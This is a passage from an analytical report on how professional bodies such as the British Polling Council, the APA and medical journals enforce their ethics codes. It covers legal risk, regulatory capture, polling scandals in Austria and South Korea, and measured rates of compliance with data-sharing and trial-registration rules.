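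The three polls alone cost eight times the council's income. As a hypothetical example of a lawsuit, suppose a suspended firm sues and the council spends £200,000 on its defence. The loser of an English case usually pays most of the winner's costs, but if the council wins and recovers 65%, it is still £70,000 short, which is more than 17 years' income. If it loses, the bill is far larger. A member can therefore frighten the council by threatening to sue, even if the member would probably lose.

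Green's warning fits unincorporated associations, which in English law have no legal existence separate from their members. Such an association can't owe money, so the volunteers who vote to suspend a member may have to pay instead. They risk losing their homes for a decision that benefits every honest pollster in the country but brings them no personal gain. Probably few volunteers would take that risk.

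The industry could easily have given the council more money. If the members' combined turnover were £200 million, a levy of 0.1% would raise £200,000 a year, fifty times the council's present income of £4,000. Parliament had also given the industry notice. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended expanding the council's remit to include "a more substantial oversight function", with independent people involved, according to UK Parliament's *Time for better oversight of polling and online political communications*. The council could not have done this on £4,000. According to a follow-up report from UK Parliament, the committee addressed its most important recommendations to the council rather than to ministers because Britain has no formal regulation of political polling beyond a ban on publishing results while people are voting.

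The council does have legitimate reasons to go slowly. It had asked JL Partners for information and owed the firm a chance to reply, and the police were looking at the same polls. It also has to avoid being used for party politics. In March 2026, six months before the broadcast, Farage accused YouGov of breaking BPC rules by understating Reform's support, which YouGov put about five points lower than other major pollsters did. *Why Farage went to war with YouGov* (Croft, 2026) reports that YouGov was measuring support in two ways, and that the lower figure allowed for tactical voting. A council that suspended firms quickly would get more complaints of this kind. But none of this explains a fear of losing one's home, and whether the published polls named a client doesn't depend on whether anyone broke election law.

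### What a punished firm can sue for

A firm that an association punishes can sue for defamation. In England the defendant has to prove that a damaging statement was true, although since 2013 a company has had to show that the statement caused or was likely to cause it serious financial loss. The BPC's announcement was unusually safe because a co-founder of the firm had admitted the central fact on film.

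Legal risk is another reason to prefer disclosure rules. AAPOR stopped naming disguised fundraisers after the legal threat of 2001. If it had continued, it might have had to show in court that a mailing was not a genuine survey, which is open to argument. Its censure of Strategic Vision also drew a threat to sue, but AAPOR stood firm. That censure said only that the firm had withheld particular details, which was a simpler factual claim. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

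An association that suspends or expels a member also risks being overruled in court. Its rules are a contract with its members, and English judges will overturn an expulsion if the committee misread the rules or denied the member a fair hearing. In *Lee v Showmen's Guild* (1952), a fairground operators' guild had fined Frank Lee £100 for "unfair competition" and expelled him when he didn't pay. The Court of Appeal held that nothing Lee had done could count as unfair competition under the guild's rules, and declared the expulsion void.

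American courts tend not to interfere with an association that has followed a fair procedure. The American Association of Neurological Surgeons suspended Donald Austin for six months over expert evidence he had given against another surgeon. Austin sued, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled for the association, which had given him a hearing. Associations that follow a fair procedure can win these cases, but only if they can afford to defend them.

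### Competition law

Members of a trade association are usually competitors, so a rule they agree on may be an illegal restraint on competition. The leading American case concerned the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which forbade members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the US Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US law against restraints on competition. The court accepted that professions could have ethical rules, but would not let them decide that competition itself was bad for the public.

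The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, then challenged other codes. In 1979 it ordered the American Medical Association to stop restricting truthful advertising by doctors, while allowing it to keep rules against deceptive advertising. An evenly split Supreme Court left the order in place in 1982. In 2013 the FTC acted against the Music Teachers National Association, whose code discouraged members from recruiting other teachers' pupils, and the association agreed to drop the provision.

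The FTC does not always win. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a lower court had not examined closely enough whether a California dental association's advertising rules harmed patients, and the FTC eventually dropped the case. But even a small association has to consider what it would cost to find out whether its code is lawful.

Under these decisions, a rule that pollsters must name their clients is fairly safe, since it doesn't stop anyone from offering a cheaper poll. A ban on opt-in panels would be much riskier because it would shut out the cheapest firms, and a court would want proof that the ban benefited the public. The blacklist that Warren Mitofsky once planned for AAPOR would have been riskier still, since it amounted to a call for a boycott.

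Britain's Competition Act 1998 also covers decisions by trade associations. BPC members compete with JL Partners for clients, so a suspended member could claim its rivals had colluded against it. That claim would probably fail if the council treated every member alike, but answering it would still cost money.

### The historians who stopped judging

The American Historical Association (AHA) had investigated complaints of plagiarism and other misconduct since the late 1980s, but in 2003 it decided to stop. It had found that its process did little to deter misconduct. It kept its cases confidential, so other historians learned nothing from them, and it had no serious penalty to impose. The investigations also took up a great deal of its volunteers' time, which the AHA chose to spend on advice and teaching materials about plagiarism instead.

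The timing was awkward, because several well-known historians had just been publicly accused of plagiarism or misuse of evidence. In the most serious case, the historian's employer and the university that had given his book a prize had the power to act. Michael Bellesiles of Emory University had published *Arming America* (2000), a history of gun ownership, and critics could not find some of the records it relied on. Emory appointed three outside historians to investigate. Bellesiles resigned after their critical report appeared in 2002, and Columbia University withdrew the book's Bancroft Prize.

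Those facts make the AHA's decision easy to defend. An employer can see a historian's notes and end a career, and the association could do neither. But many popular historians have no university employer, so the decision left nobody in the profession to hear a complaint against them. The AHA also gave up the ability to state publicly that a particular act breaks the profession's rules, though doing so takes few resources. That ability was already almost useless because the AHA kept its findings confidential. Publishing them would have addressed the complaint that nobody learned from them, but it would also have exposed the AHA to the legal risks that now worry the BPC.

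### What would make punishment safer

Incorporation is the cheapest remedy. It requires a registration fee, annual accounts and some paperwork. The MRS is a company limited by guarantee, so it can be sued in its own name and its members owe only a token sum if it fails. Incorporation would protect the BPC's officers from most of the council's debts, including its legal bills. It would not fully protect an officer who personally approved a libellous statement, because in English law people remain responsible for what they publish.

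Insurance covers much of that gap. Many American associations buy policies that pay for legal defence when someone sues over a disciplinary decision. The premium might well exceed £4,000, so the BPC's members would have to pay more. An insurer may also prefer to settle a case that the association wants to fight, and it will expect the association to follow its written procedure exactly. Member firms could instead promise to cover the officers' legal costs themselves, but the firm under investigation would be one of those making the promise.

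Independent panels address the complaint that competitors are judging a rival. The MRS tribunal includes outsiders for this reason, and Emory, as an employer, used three historians in the same way. Outsiders must be paid, or at least persuaded to serve, and they need time to learn the subject. They make a court less likely to find bias, but they don't remove the cost of going to court, so a panel is little use to a body that has neither a company nor insurance behind it.

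Legal protection for honest rulings does the most to reduce associations' reluctance to punish. British law already provides some. Under the Defamation Act 1996, a fair and accurate report of a trade or professional association's decision about someone under its authority has "qualified privilege", so a claimant generally has to prove malice. A newspaper that reports a suspension therefore has a good defence. But the privilege only helps once someone has sued, and it doesn't apply to claims about contract or competition.

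The United States has gone further for medicine. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, turned down a partnership in the local clinic and set up a competing practice. Doctors from the clinic then took part in a review of Patrick's work that threatened his hospital privileges. Patrick sued under competition law, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the court tripled as the law requires. While the case was on appeal, Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986. It shields reviewers from most damages if they reasonably believed they were improving care, made a reasonable effort to find the facts and gave the doctor notice and a fair hearing.

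The courts presume that reviewers have met these conditions unless the doctor shows otherwise, so the law that protects honest committees also makes it harder for a doctor like Patrick to win. Congress judged this worthwhile in medicine because incompetent surgeons kill people. A law to protect pollsters would be harder to justify, especially when the BPC's members could buy most of the same protection for a small fraction of their turnover.

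## When a profession serves those it should judge

A law that protects disciplinary committees helps only if the committees want to do their job. A captured body is a rule-making body that has come to serve the interests of those it should judge, or of their clients. Its officers leave someone unpunished because they are on that person's side, whereas the British Polling Council's officers feared the consequences for themselves of punishing someone.

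The idea of regulatory capture comes from research on government regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep competitors out. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard, under which a regulator is captured only if its rules repeatedly favour the industry over the public and the industry set out to achieve this. Their standard is sensible because people tend to see capture in any decision they dislike, but it is hard to apply to a professional body, whose members write the rules themselves and can see their colleagues' point of view without being lobbied.

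### Four tests

Four tests help to tell capture from ordinary sympathy between colleagues, and the simplest is whether an association depends on one firm's money. An association that gets 2% of its income from each of 50 firms can afford to lose any one of them, but if a single firm pays 40%, expelling it would mean sacking staff. The dependence can also be indirect, as when one organisation employs so much of the profession that members' careers depend on its goodwill.

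The committee's membership also matters. Some insiders belong on it, because a committee on military research with nobody who has done any would write foolish rules. It is more worrying if most members work for the organisation the rules will restrict, or if that organisation helped choose them.

One way to check for capture when a rule changes is to ask who can now do something the old rule prevented. Commercial pollsters gained from AAPOR's 2015 retreat over naming sponsors, but they were a minority on the committee and members had objected openly, so it looks more like successful lobbying than capture.

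The last test is whether complaints against powerful people fail, but there are few such complaints to count. Suppose an association upholds a quarter of all complaints but none of the eight against its most powerful members. Even if it treated everyone alike, this would happen about 10% of the time (0.75⁸). How the association handled each complaint is therefore better evidence than the totals.

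None of this applies to a firm that simply cheats. In August 2026 an organisation admitted that it had invented polls as a "short-term social experiment", after at least one news outlet, some poll aggregators and a political candidate had shared the figures. AAPOR (2026), which had nothing to gain from the fraud, strongly and publicly condemned it. A captured association would have found a reason to call the polls acceptable.

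### Psychologists and interrogation

The best-documented case of capture in a research profession involves the American Psychological Association (APA), whose ethics code covers psychologists' experiments as well as their work with patients. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US military and the CIA held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and at secret sites abroad. Psychologists advised the interrogators, who used harsh methods including sleep deprivation and, in CIA custody, waterboarding.

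In August 2002 the APA adopted a new ethics code. The old code told psychologists whose ethical duties conflicted with the law to make their commitment to the code known and try to resolve the conflict. The new code added that, if this failed, they could obey the law, regulations or other governing legal authority. This would protect a therapist whom a judge ordered to hand over a patient's records, but it could also protect a military psychologist who followed orders. Critics called it the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi officials who said at their trials that they had only obeyed orders. According to Courthouse News, an investigation that the APA later commissioned found that the change was not a direct response to the September 11 attacks. The military benefited from the new rule, but that alone does not show that anyone wrote it for that purpose.

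The evidence about 2005 is much stronger. That June, an APA task force met for three days to decide whether psychologists could ethically take part in national security interrogations. Six of its nine voting members had worked for the military or the intelligence agencies. One of the other three, Jean Maria Arrigo, warned that the panel was weighted towards the Defense Department's concerns. According to a commentary in Scientific American, Arrigo wanted the guidelines to include Geneva Conventions protections and forbid particular techniques. An APA board member attacked these criticisms and wrote in an open letter that Arrigo's "troubled upbringing" had influenced them.

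The task force concluded that psychologists could properly advise interrogators but must not take part in torture or other cruel treatment. It did not list the techniques that this ruled out, so a psychologist could decide that keeping a prisoner awake for days was not cruel. The American Medical Association's ban on "sexual misconduct" had the same weakness, because it did not define the term. The APA's board adopted the guidelines within days, without a vote by the council that represents the members.

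### What the Hoffman report found

In 2014 a book by the journalist James Risen described contacts between APA officials and the government over interrogation. The APA then hired a law firm, Sidley Austin, to investigate. *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015) concluded that key APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department to produce "loose, high-level ethical guidelines", as quoted in *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'* (Sutton, 2015). According to Courthouse News, the guidelines were "virtually identical" to the department's internal ones, and the task force was particularly motivated to "please and curry favor" with the department so that the profession could grow.

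The Department of Defense had a lot to offer the American Psychological Association (APA). It is one of the largest employers of psychologists in the United States, and in the 1990s it trained some of them to prescribe drugs, a right that the APA wanted for psychologists everywhere. A profession that limited its role in interrogations could lose favor with the department. In 2006 the American Psychiatric Association declared that psychiatrists should not take part directly in interrogations, and the Pentagon soon said it would prefer to use psychologists.

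According to Sutton, Hoffman and colleagues also found that the APA had improperly handled ethics complaints against prominent national security psychologists. The best-known complaint concerned an army psychologist who had taken part in interrogations at Guantánamo. The ethics office closed it at the end of 2013, after more than six years, without bringing charges. The office had helped draft the 2005 guidelines, so it would have had to fault its own work to find that a psychologist who followed them had done wrong.

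### How the APA reversed itself

Members had tried to change the policy long before the report. In 2008 they forced a referendum on barring psychologists from working in places where the government held people outside international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent third party. About 59% of those voting supported it, but the APA did not make the ban enforceable under its code. In 2010 it closed the gap opened by the 2002 change, adding that nobody could use the clause to justify violating human rights. It withdrew the 2005 guidelines in 2013.

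The Hoffman report had a faster effect. The APA published it in July 2015, and within weeks the ethics director and the chief executive had left or announced that they would. According to Psychiatric News, Nadine Kaslow, a former APA president, apologized for "not listening to the critics", and the association planned to re-examine the place of its ethics office. That August the APA's council voted to ban psychologists from national security interrogations. Larry James, a retired army colonel who had sat on the 2005 task force, cast the only vote against.

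Ten years passed between the task force and the ban. Although the members elect the council, their referendum changed the policy less than a journalist's book and an outside law firm did.

### The people the report named

The report's critics have serious objections. Hoffman issued a revised version with a sheet of corrections after receiving comments. The APA's division for military psychologists, the Society for Military Psychology, sent the board a task force report that questioned the review's accuracy and completeness. The society's *Hoffman Independent Review* puts the cost of the review at almost $5 million and calls the resulting policy changes "reactive and aggressive". The society's members had an obvious interest in the outcome, but so did the opponents of the 2005 guidelines, who had been making the same accusations for years.

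The central dispute is about the Defense Department's own rules. The military psychologists argue that by 2005 those rules already prohibited abuse, so guidelines that matched them were not loose. If they are right, the case that APA officials protected torturers is much weaker, but that would not refute the charge that the department had captured the APA. An ethics code is supposed to be a separate check on an employer, and a professional body gives up that check when it copies the employer's rules, even good ones. If the department had later changed its rules, the APA would have had no standard of its own.

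James and two other retired military psychologists, Morgan Banks and Debra Dunivin, sued for defamation, together with two former APA officials. The colonels say that the report falsely accused them of promoting torture. The Psychology Times' *"Hoffman Report" Defamation Suit Continues in Washington, DC* (2018) reports that an Ohio judge dismissed the first suit in 2017 for lack of jurisdiction and that the plaintiffs filed again in Washington. A court there dismissed the second suit under a law meant to stop people from using lawsuits to silence critics. *DC high court issues concerning anti-SLAPP ruling*, published by the American press-freedom group RCFP, describes how an appeals panel weakened that law in September 2023. According to News/Media Alliance (2023), a publishers' trade body that supported the APA in court, the appeals court vacated the panel's decision in January 2024 so that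 the full court could rehear the case.

Almost nine years after the report, the courts were still dealing with procedural questions and had not decided whether its accusations were true. This matters because Carpenter and Moss's standard depends on intent, which the people named in the report dispute. But establishing who sat on the task force, how quickly the board acted and which office handled the complaints does not require knowing what any official intended. The APA case meets all four tests, if "who pays" includes an employer on which much of the profession relied. It counts as capture by the definition used here, and if the Hoffman report is right, it also meets Carpenter and Moss's stricter standard.

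### The Austrian polls

The Austrian affair involved far more obvious misuse of money, but it wasn't capture. In October 2021 police searched the offices of Chancellor Sebastian Kurz, the finance ministry and his party's headquarters. Prosecutors suspected that from 2016, when Kurz was foreign minister and hoped to lead the party, the finance ministry had paid for polls that flattered him and damaged his rival. They believed that false invoices disguised some of the polls as ministry research, and that a tabloid published the results in return for more than a million euros of ministry advertising. Kurz denied wrongdoing but resigned within days.

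The pollster was Sabine Beinschab, founder of the firm Research Affairs. Daily Research News Online's *Austrian Polling Allegations 'Damaging Trust'* (2021) reports that police arrested Beinschab on suspicion of wiping a hard drive shortly before the raids. ESOMAR and VMÖ, Austria's association of market researchers, responded by stressing their zero-tolerance policy on unethical practices.

The polls had been appearing for years when investigators learned of the arrangement from messages on the phone of Thomas Schmid, a senior ministry official. They had seized the phone while looking into a different matter. No complaint to a professional body played a part. The newspaper's readers would have had little reason to complain, since the money came through an invoice for something else. Even a rule requiring pollsters to name their funder would have depended on the honesty of people who, according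 to prosecutors, were writing false invoices.

Beinschab and Schmid both later cooperated with the prosecutors. By May 2025 the prosecutors had not charged Kurz over the polls. He had stood trial only for allegedly giving false evidence to a parliamentary committee about appointments at a state holding company, and an appeals court overturned his conviction that month.

If the allegations are true, a ministry bought a pollster but not the pollsters' association, which wrote no rule to suit Kurz and had no committee for his allies to sit on. The association could condemn the conduct only after someone else had found it, a fault that recurs throughout the history of survey codes.

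### South Korea's Myung Tae-kyun affair

Unlike Austria, South Korea had a polling regulator with legal powers. According to the National Election Commission's *National Election Survey Deliberation Commission*, the regulator dates from 2014. It has powers that the British Polling Council lacks. It can summon people, demand documents and seize evidence. It also requires pollsters to register and to file the client's name, the method, the response rate and the sampling error before they publish an election poll.

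The rules protect voters from misleading published polls, so they cover unpublished ones much less. Myung Tae-kyun, a self-described power broker, used this gap. In 2021 and 2022 a research institute linked to him ran a series of private polls on the presidential race, which Yoon Suk Yeol won in March 2022. Asia Business Daily's *Using Election Polls for Political Actions* reports suspicions that Myung altered the polls by changing the number of respondents in each group or the weights for age. Pollsters normally had to notify the regulator two days before an election poll, but the law exempted polls that agencies conducted themselves and polls commissioned by large online media.

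A private poll can influence an election without voters seeing the results. If a party's leaders believe a candidate is five points ahead, they may back that candidate for the nomination, and donors may follow.

In November 2024 the opposition lawmaker Park Eun-jung published an expert analysis of the polls. According to Asia Business Daily's *The Core of Myeongtaegyun Gate is the Poll?*, each of the unpublished polls favourable to Yoon took one day, while other firms' published polls took about two. The institute reported a response rate of 7.91%, against 5.05% at other firms. At those rates, 1,000 interviews would need about 12,600 people instead of 19,800. These figures are suspicious but not decisive, because PNR, the firm Park suspected of colluding with the institute, reported almost the same rate in its published polls. The original data would settle the matter, but Park said it was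 missing from the institute's files.

Prosecutors did not rely mainly on the manipulation. They charged the politicians with accepting the polls free, which they treated as an illegal political donation. The results so far are:

| Defendant | Polls at issue | First court | Appeal court | Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Keon-hee, Yoon's wife | 58 | Acquitted | Acquitted | Acquittal final, 19 November 2026 |
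| Yoon Suk Yeol, former president | 58 | Two years in prison, over 14 polls | Acquitted, 7 October 2026 | Prosecutors planned to appeal |
| Myung Tae-kyun | 58 | 18 months in prison | Acquitted, 7 October 2026 | Prosecutors planned to appeal |
| Oh Se-hoon, mayor of Seoul | 10 | Fined 10 million won | Acquitted, 23 October 2026 | Prosecutors planned to appeal |

The court that convicted Yoon in July 2026 accepted that the polls used manipulated data and found that he had pressed his party to nominate Myung's preferred candidate in return (ABC News, *South Korean court sentences ousted President Yoon to 2 years*, 2026). The appeal court found no evidence of any agreement. In its view, Myung had supplied the results on his own initiative to show his value and influence (Lee, *Ex-President Yoon Suk Yeol acquitted on appeal over free polls*, 2026). It also held that the polls gave Yoon no benefit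 that could be measured as property (The Korea Times, *Appeals court acquits ex-President Yoon in 'free opinion polls' case*, 2026).

The Supreme Court's ruling on Kim was narrower. 최 (2026), in *김건희 징역 4년 확정"…'명태균 여론조사' 무죄*, reports that ten justices accepted that free polls can be an illegal donation if the provider bears a cost that belongs to the candidate. They acquitted Kim because Myung had run the polls for his own purposes, including advertising the institute. Two dissenting justices would have convicted her over 12 of the 58 polls, because they thought it enough that the recipients knew someone else was paying for research done as part of the candidate's political activity. The ruling makes Yoon's acquittal more likely to stand, since his case involves the same polls and the same alleged agreement.

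Oh's case concerned polls before the 2021 mayoral election, for which a businessman had paid 33 million won. *Seoul Mayor Oh Se-hoon acquitted in political funds case* (Jung, 2026) reports that it failed instead because the appeal judges did not believe Myung's testimony, which they found was the only direct evidence that Oh had requested the polls.

South Korea's criminal courts have spent years on the affair without settling whether the polls were honest, which would be the first question under a polling code. These acquittals depended instead on who had agreed to what and who should have paid, and a poll that nobody asked for is not a donation, even if it was rigged.

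The regulator does not look captured. Each party with at least 20 seats in the National Assembly recommends one of its nine commissioners, so even three such parties would pick only a minority. The remaining seats go to scholars, lawyers and polling experts. But the law does not let the regulator oversee private polls, and the people who could change the law benefit from this gap. In Asia Business Daily's *Measures to Prevent Public Opinion Manipulation by Women's Commission and Others*, the regulator's chair predicts strong opposition if the law covered candidates' and parties' private polls, and complains that the media resist being brought into the registration system. In March 2025 a lawmaker proposed ending the media's exemption from reporting. The case passes the test of who gains, but the beneficiaries are legislators and newspapers, so it is an example of the politics of lawmaking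 rather than the capture of a profession.

The profession had meanwhile written its own rules. Asia Business Daily's *Political and Election Polls ARS Discontinued* reports that in October 2023 the Korea Association of Research Agencies, which represents 34 firms, set its first standards for political telephone polls and banned automated calls. The ban benefits members that employ human interviewers, because it makes cheaper rivals look second-rate. But it applied only to the association's own members, whereas the kind of capture Stigler described would have required the state to ban those rivals.

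### Ethics boards that charge for approval

American rules on ethics boards grew out of medical scandals. Universities and hospitals run their own boards, but a drug company can also pay a commercial board to review its study. Federal rules bar board members with a conflicting interest from voting on a study, but do not stop the board itself from depending on fees from the companies whose studies it reviews.

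In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three commercial review boards by inventing a device company and a study of a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens after an operation. Two boards rejected the study, but the third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it. Congressional investigators found that Coast had turned down only one of the several hundred proposals it had reviewed over five years. Coast said it was the victim of fraud, but it closed within weeks.

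GAO also set up a fake ethics board and registered it with the federal health department. A real research company then sent documents from a human trial to the fake board.

The test is too small to show how many commercial boards were careless, and it included no university boards for comparison. But two refusals out of three offer less protection than they seem to, because a company can keep asking. Suppose there are ten boards, and each has a 10% chance of approving a dangerous study. The chance that at least one of them will is

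1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65.

A company that shops around therefore has about a two in three chance of approval, even though every board decides correctly nine times in ten. The Food and Drug Administration considered requiring companies to tell a board about earlier reviews, which would have made shopping around harder, but it dropped the idea in 2006.

Commercial boards are more plainly paid by those they judge than any other body described here. That doesn't mean they are captured, and the two boards that rejected GAO's study gave up a client by doing so. They are also not professional bodies, because they apply rules that the government wrote and cannot change them to suit a customer. Coast is better described as a bad firm in a market that gives firms a reason to be lenient. That market has since grown, with commercial boards' share of reviews of new drug research rising from 25% in 2012 to 48%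 in 2021, according to a 2023 GAO report.

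## Whether scientists follow their journals' rules

If one journal rejects a paper, the scientist can send it to another, much as a company can keep looking for a lenient ethics board. But whether a code works is easier to check in science than in polling, because outsiders can read both the published papers and the journals' rules. They can compare a batch of papers with the rule and count how many comply.

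### How to build a compliance rate

The main difficulty in calculating a compliance rate is its denominator, the number of cases the rule covered. *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?* describes an audit of 157 randomly chosen research articles that the *BMJ* published between 2009 and 2015. In 50 of them, the authors indicated that their data were available in some way. The auditors emailed 38 of these authors. Sixteen replied, and six sent data.

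| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every article in the sample | 6 / 157 | 4% |
| Authors who had offered data and received a request | 6 / 38 | 16% |
| Authors who replied | 6 / 16 | 38% |

Authors kept their promises to share data 16% of the time, or 13% if we exclude one of the six data sets, which the auditors could not confirm matched its article. The highest figure overstates compliance because it leaves out the 22 authors who broke their promises by ignoring the email. The lowest understates it because most of the 157 had never offered to share data.

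Comparisons between studies often ignore whether the researchers had agreed to share their data. Discover's *How Accessible Is Psychology Data?* quotes a comparison that puts the sharing rate at 4.5% for the *BMJ* (seven data sets out of 157) and at 27% and 38% for two groups of psychology journals. The psychologists look at least six times as open, but all of them had accepted a rule about sharing, while about two-thirds of the *BMJ* authors had not offered any data.

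### Data that authors promised to share

The 27% comes from the best-known test of a data-sharing rule. The APA's ethics code forbids psychologists to withhold published data from competent colleagues who want to verify the results, as long as they can protect participants' confidentiality. Authors in the APA's journals sign a certificate that they comply with the code. In June 2005 Jelte Wicherts and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam requested the data from 141 recent papers in four of these journals to check whether a few extreme values had driven the results.

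After six months and more than 400 emails, the researchers requesting data had received it for 38 papers. The share of studies for which they got data ranged from 15% at one journal to 41% at another. It was 22% at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, where similar requests in the early 1970s had a 75% success rate. The APA had no guidelines on storing and sharing data at that time. Much else changed over the next 30 years, but the later rule evidently didn't keep the rate up.

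Wicherts and his colleagues blamed the workload for authors' failure to share data. Preparing a usable file takes hours, doesn't benefit the author, and risks exposing mistakes. *Willingness to Share Research Data* checked 49 of the papers for such mistakes. Twenty-one authors had shared their data, thirteen had never answered, three had refused, and twelve had promised to send the data but still hadn't six years later. Among results presented as statistically significant, 36 of 587 (6%) were misreported where the authors had not shared, against 13 of 561 (2%) where they had. Some authors may have been hiding weak work, but it is just as likely that people with untidy files make more errors and also can't find their data.

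Later tests had similar results. *Are We Wasting a Good Crisis?* reports requests for data from 394 papers published in 2012, again in four APA journals, after several scandals had led psychologists to talk a great deal about openness. This time 38% of authors sent data. Savage and Vickers (2009), in *Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals*, asked ten authors for data after their papers had appeared in journals that explicitly required sharing. Four refused, and none of the four changed their mind when reminded of the rule. The largest test, reported by Gabelica and colleagues in *Breaking the silence of sharing data in medical research*, covered 1,792 papers whose authors had offered data on reasonable request. Only 123 authors (6.9%) supplied the data in a usable form.

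Many journals now ask for a data-sharing statement in each paper. Federer, Belter and colleagues (2018), in *Data sharing in PLOS ONE*, examined 47,593 papers from the first two years of such a policy. Papers without a statement became much rarer, but only about 20% of the statements pointed to a public repository, the journal's preferred method. Some journals don't enforce even the request for a statement. *Data-Sharing Statements Requested from Clinical Trials* (2025) found no statements in the trial reports of 36 of the 134 public health journals that requested them.

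### Registering trials before they start

A trial registry is a public database where researchers describe a medical trial and what they plan to measure. If they register before the first patient joins, they can't easily hide the trial when the treatment fails, or change what counts as success without leaving a record. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose members include *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its journals would publish a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if the researchers had registered it by the day the first participant enrolled. Researchers with trials already under way had until September 2005 to register them.

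Scientists responded at once, and the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry, rose by 73% between May and October 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. No voluntary rule described so far had such a quick effect.

Researchers were more likely to register a clinical trial than to register it in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* (Blanco, Loder and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. More recent studies found shares of 59% in rheumatology and 69% for Swiss trials.

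Blanco and colleagues also followed up 176 trials submitted to the *BMJ* between 2019 and 2021 without proper advance registration. Researchers had registered most of them late, typically by more than six months, and had not registered 23 at all. Journals later published 155 of the 176 (88%), only one of them in the *BMJ*. Ninety-six appeared in journals that claimed to follow the same editors' rule. Only 24 of the 155 papers mentioned the registration problem.

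These 176 trials can't give a compliance rate, because Blanco and colleagues chose them for breaking the rule. They do show that a trial refused by one journal can still be published by another that doesn't check. The ICMJE has no way of checking either. It used to list the journals that said they followed its recommendations, but stopped in April 2025 because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

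Asking authors whether they complied doesn't work well. From 2021 the *BMJ*'s submission form had an optional question about whether they had registered their trial in advance. Among those who had registered late, 72 answered, and 60 of them wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood, since the form did not define advance registration and American law allows 21 days' grace for trials it covers. But only one in ten of the late registrations were late by about 19 days or less, so the grace period explains few of them.

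*Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* covers 149 published trials of COVID-19 treatments. In journals that followed the editors' rule, researchers had registered 69% of the trials in advance, compared with 26% in other journals.

### Reporting what the trial set out to measure

Registration only helps if someone compares the plan with the paper. Suppose a useless drug goes through a trial with 14 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one will is

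1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51.

Researchers who may choose their main outcome afterwards can therefore report a success about half the time. CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that hundreds of journals endorse, lets authors change their outcomes but requires them to report the ones they planned and to declare and explain any changes.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the plan written before the trial began, and one of three senior academics repeated the check. Whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy, they sent the journal a short letter for publication.

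They had to write 58 letters because 87% of the trials broke the guidelines. A trial is in breach if it misreports even one of its roughly 14 outcomes, so the record looks better when counted by outcome. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 planned primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the 76% figure is more useful for judging whether to trust a trial's main finding. The papers also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, more than five per trial.

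The journals' responses were as revealing as the errors:

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, online only |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The editors of *Annals* argued that early plans can be wrong and that fixing outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship". That is true, but CONSORT already lets authors change outcomes if they declare the change. The *New England Journal* told Goldacre and colleagues that any interested reader could compare the documents, a task that had taken the team between one and seven hours per trial.

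The *New England Journal* had a better argument when it said that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", although it was on the list of endorsing journals. If it never required compliance, its 22 trials do not belong in the denominator. Removing them leaves 38 breaches in 45 trials, or 84%, which hardly changes the result. Goldacre and colleagues followed their own advice by declaring two outcomes that they added to their study after it had begun.

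Discrepancies in outcome reporting persist. *An investigation of discrepancies in outcome reporting and selective reporting bias* (2026) examined 42 studies that tracked a health measure before and after an intervention. It found discrepancies in 74% of the studies and 52% of the outcomes, and researchers gave a reason for about a quarter of the changes. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* (2026) covers 94 trials of exercise after knee replacement. Researchers had registered 13 of these in advance, and only four of the 13 reported a single, unaltered primary outcome.

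### Refusing papers and trusting promises

These rates suggest that scientists comply more when a journal can still refuse their paper than when they only promise to do something later. The strongest evidence on data sharing comes from *How often do cancer researchers make their data and code available*, which compares different kinds of journal policy. The table lists it with the other tests.

| Rule | When the journal can act | Cases | Followed |
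|---|---|---|---|
| Keep an offer to share data on request | After publication | 1,792 papers | 7% |
| Share data on request (psychology, 2004 papers) | After publication | 141 papers | 27% |
| Share data on request (psychology, 2012 papers) | After publication | 394 papers | 38% |
| Share data (cancer, mandatory policy) | Before publication | 29 papers | 48% |
| Include a data statement (cancer) | Before publication | 51 papers | 88% |
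| Register in advance (COVID-19, journals following the editors' rule) | Before publication | 118 trials | 69% |
| Report planned outcomes or declare changes | Before publication | 67 trials | 13% |

The last row is an exception. The five journals could have sent every one of those papers back, and two of them told Goldacre and colleagues that they checked for discrepancies. The likely reason is the time checking takes. An editor can see in seconds that a data statement is missing, but comparing outcomes can take most of a day. So the power to refuse a paper helps mainly when the check is quick enough for editors to do it every time.

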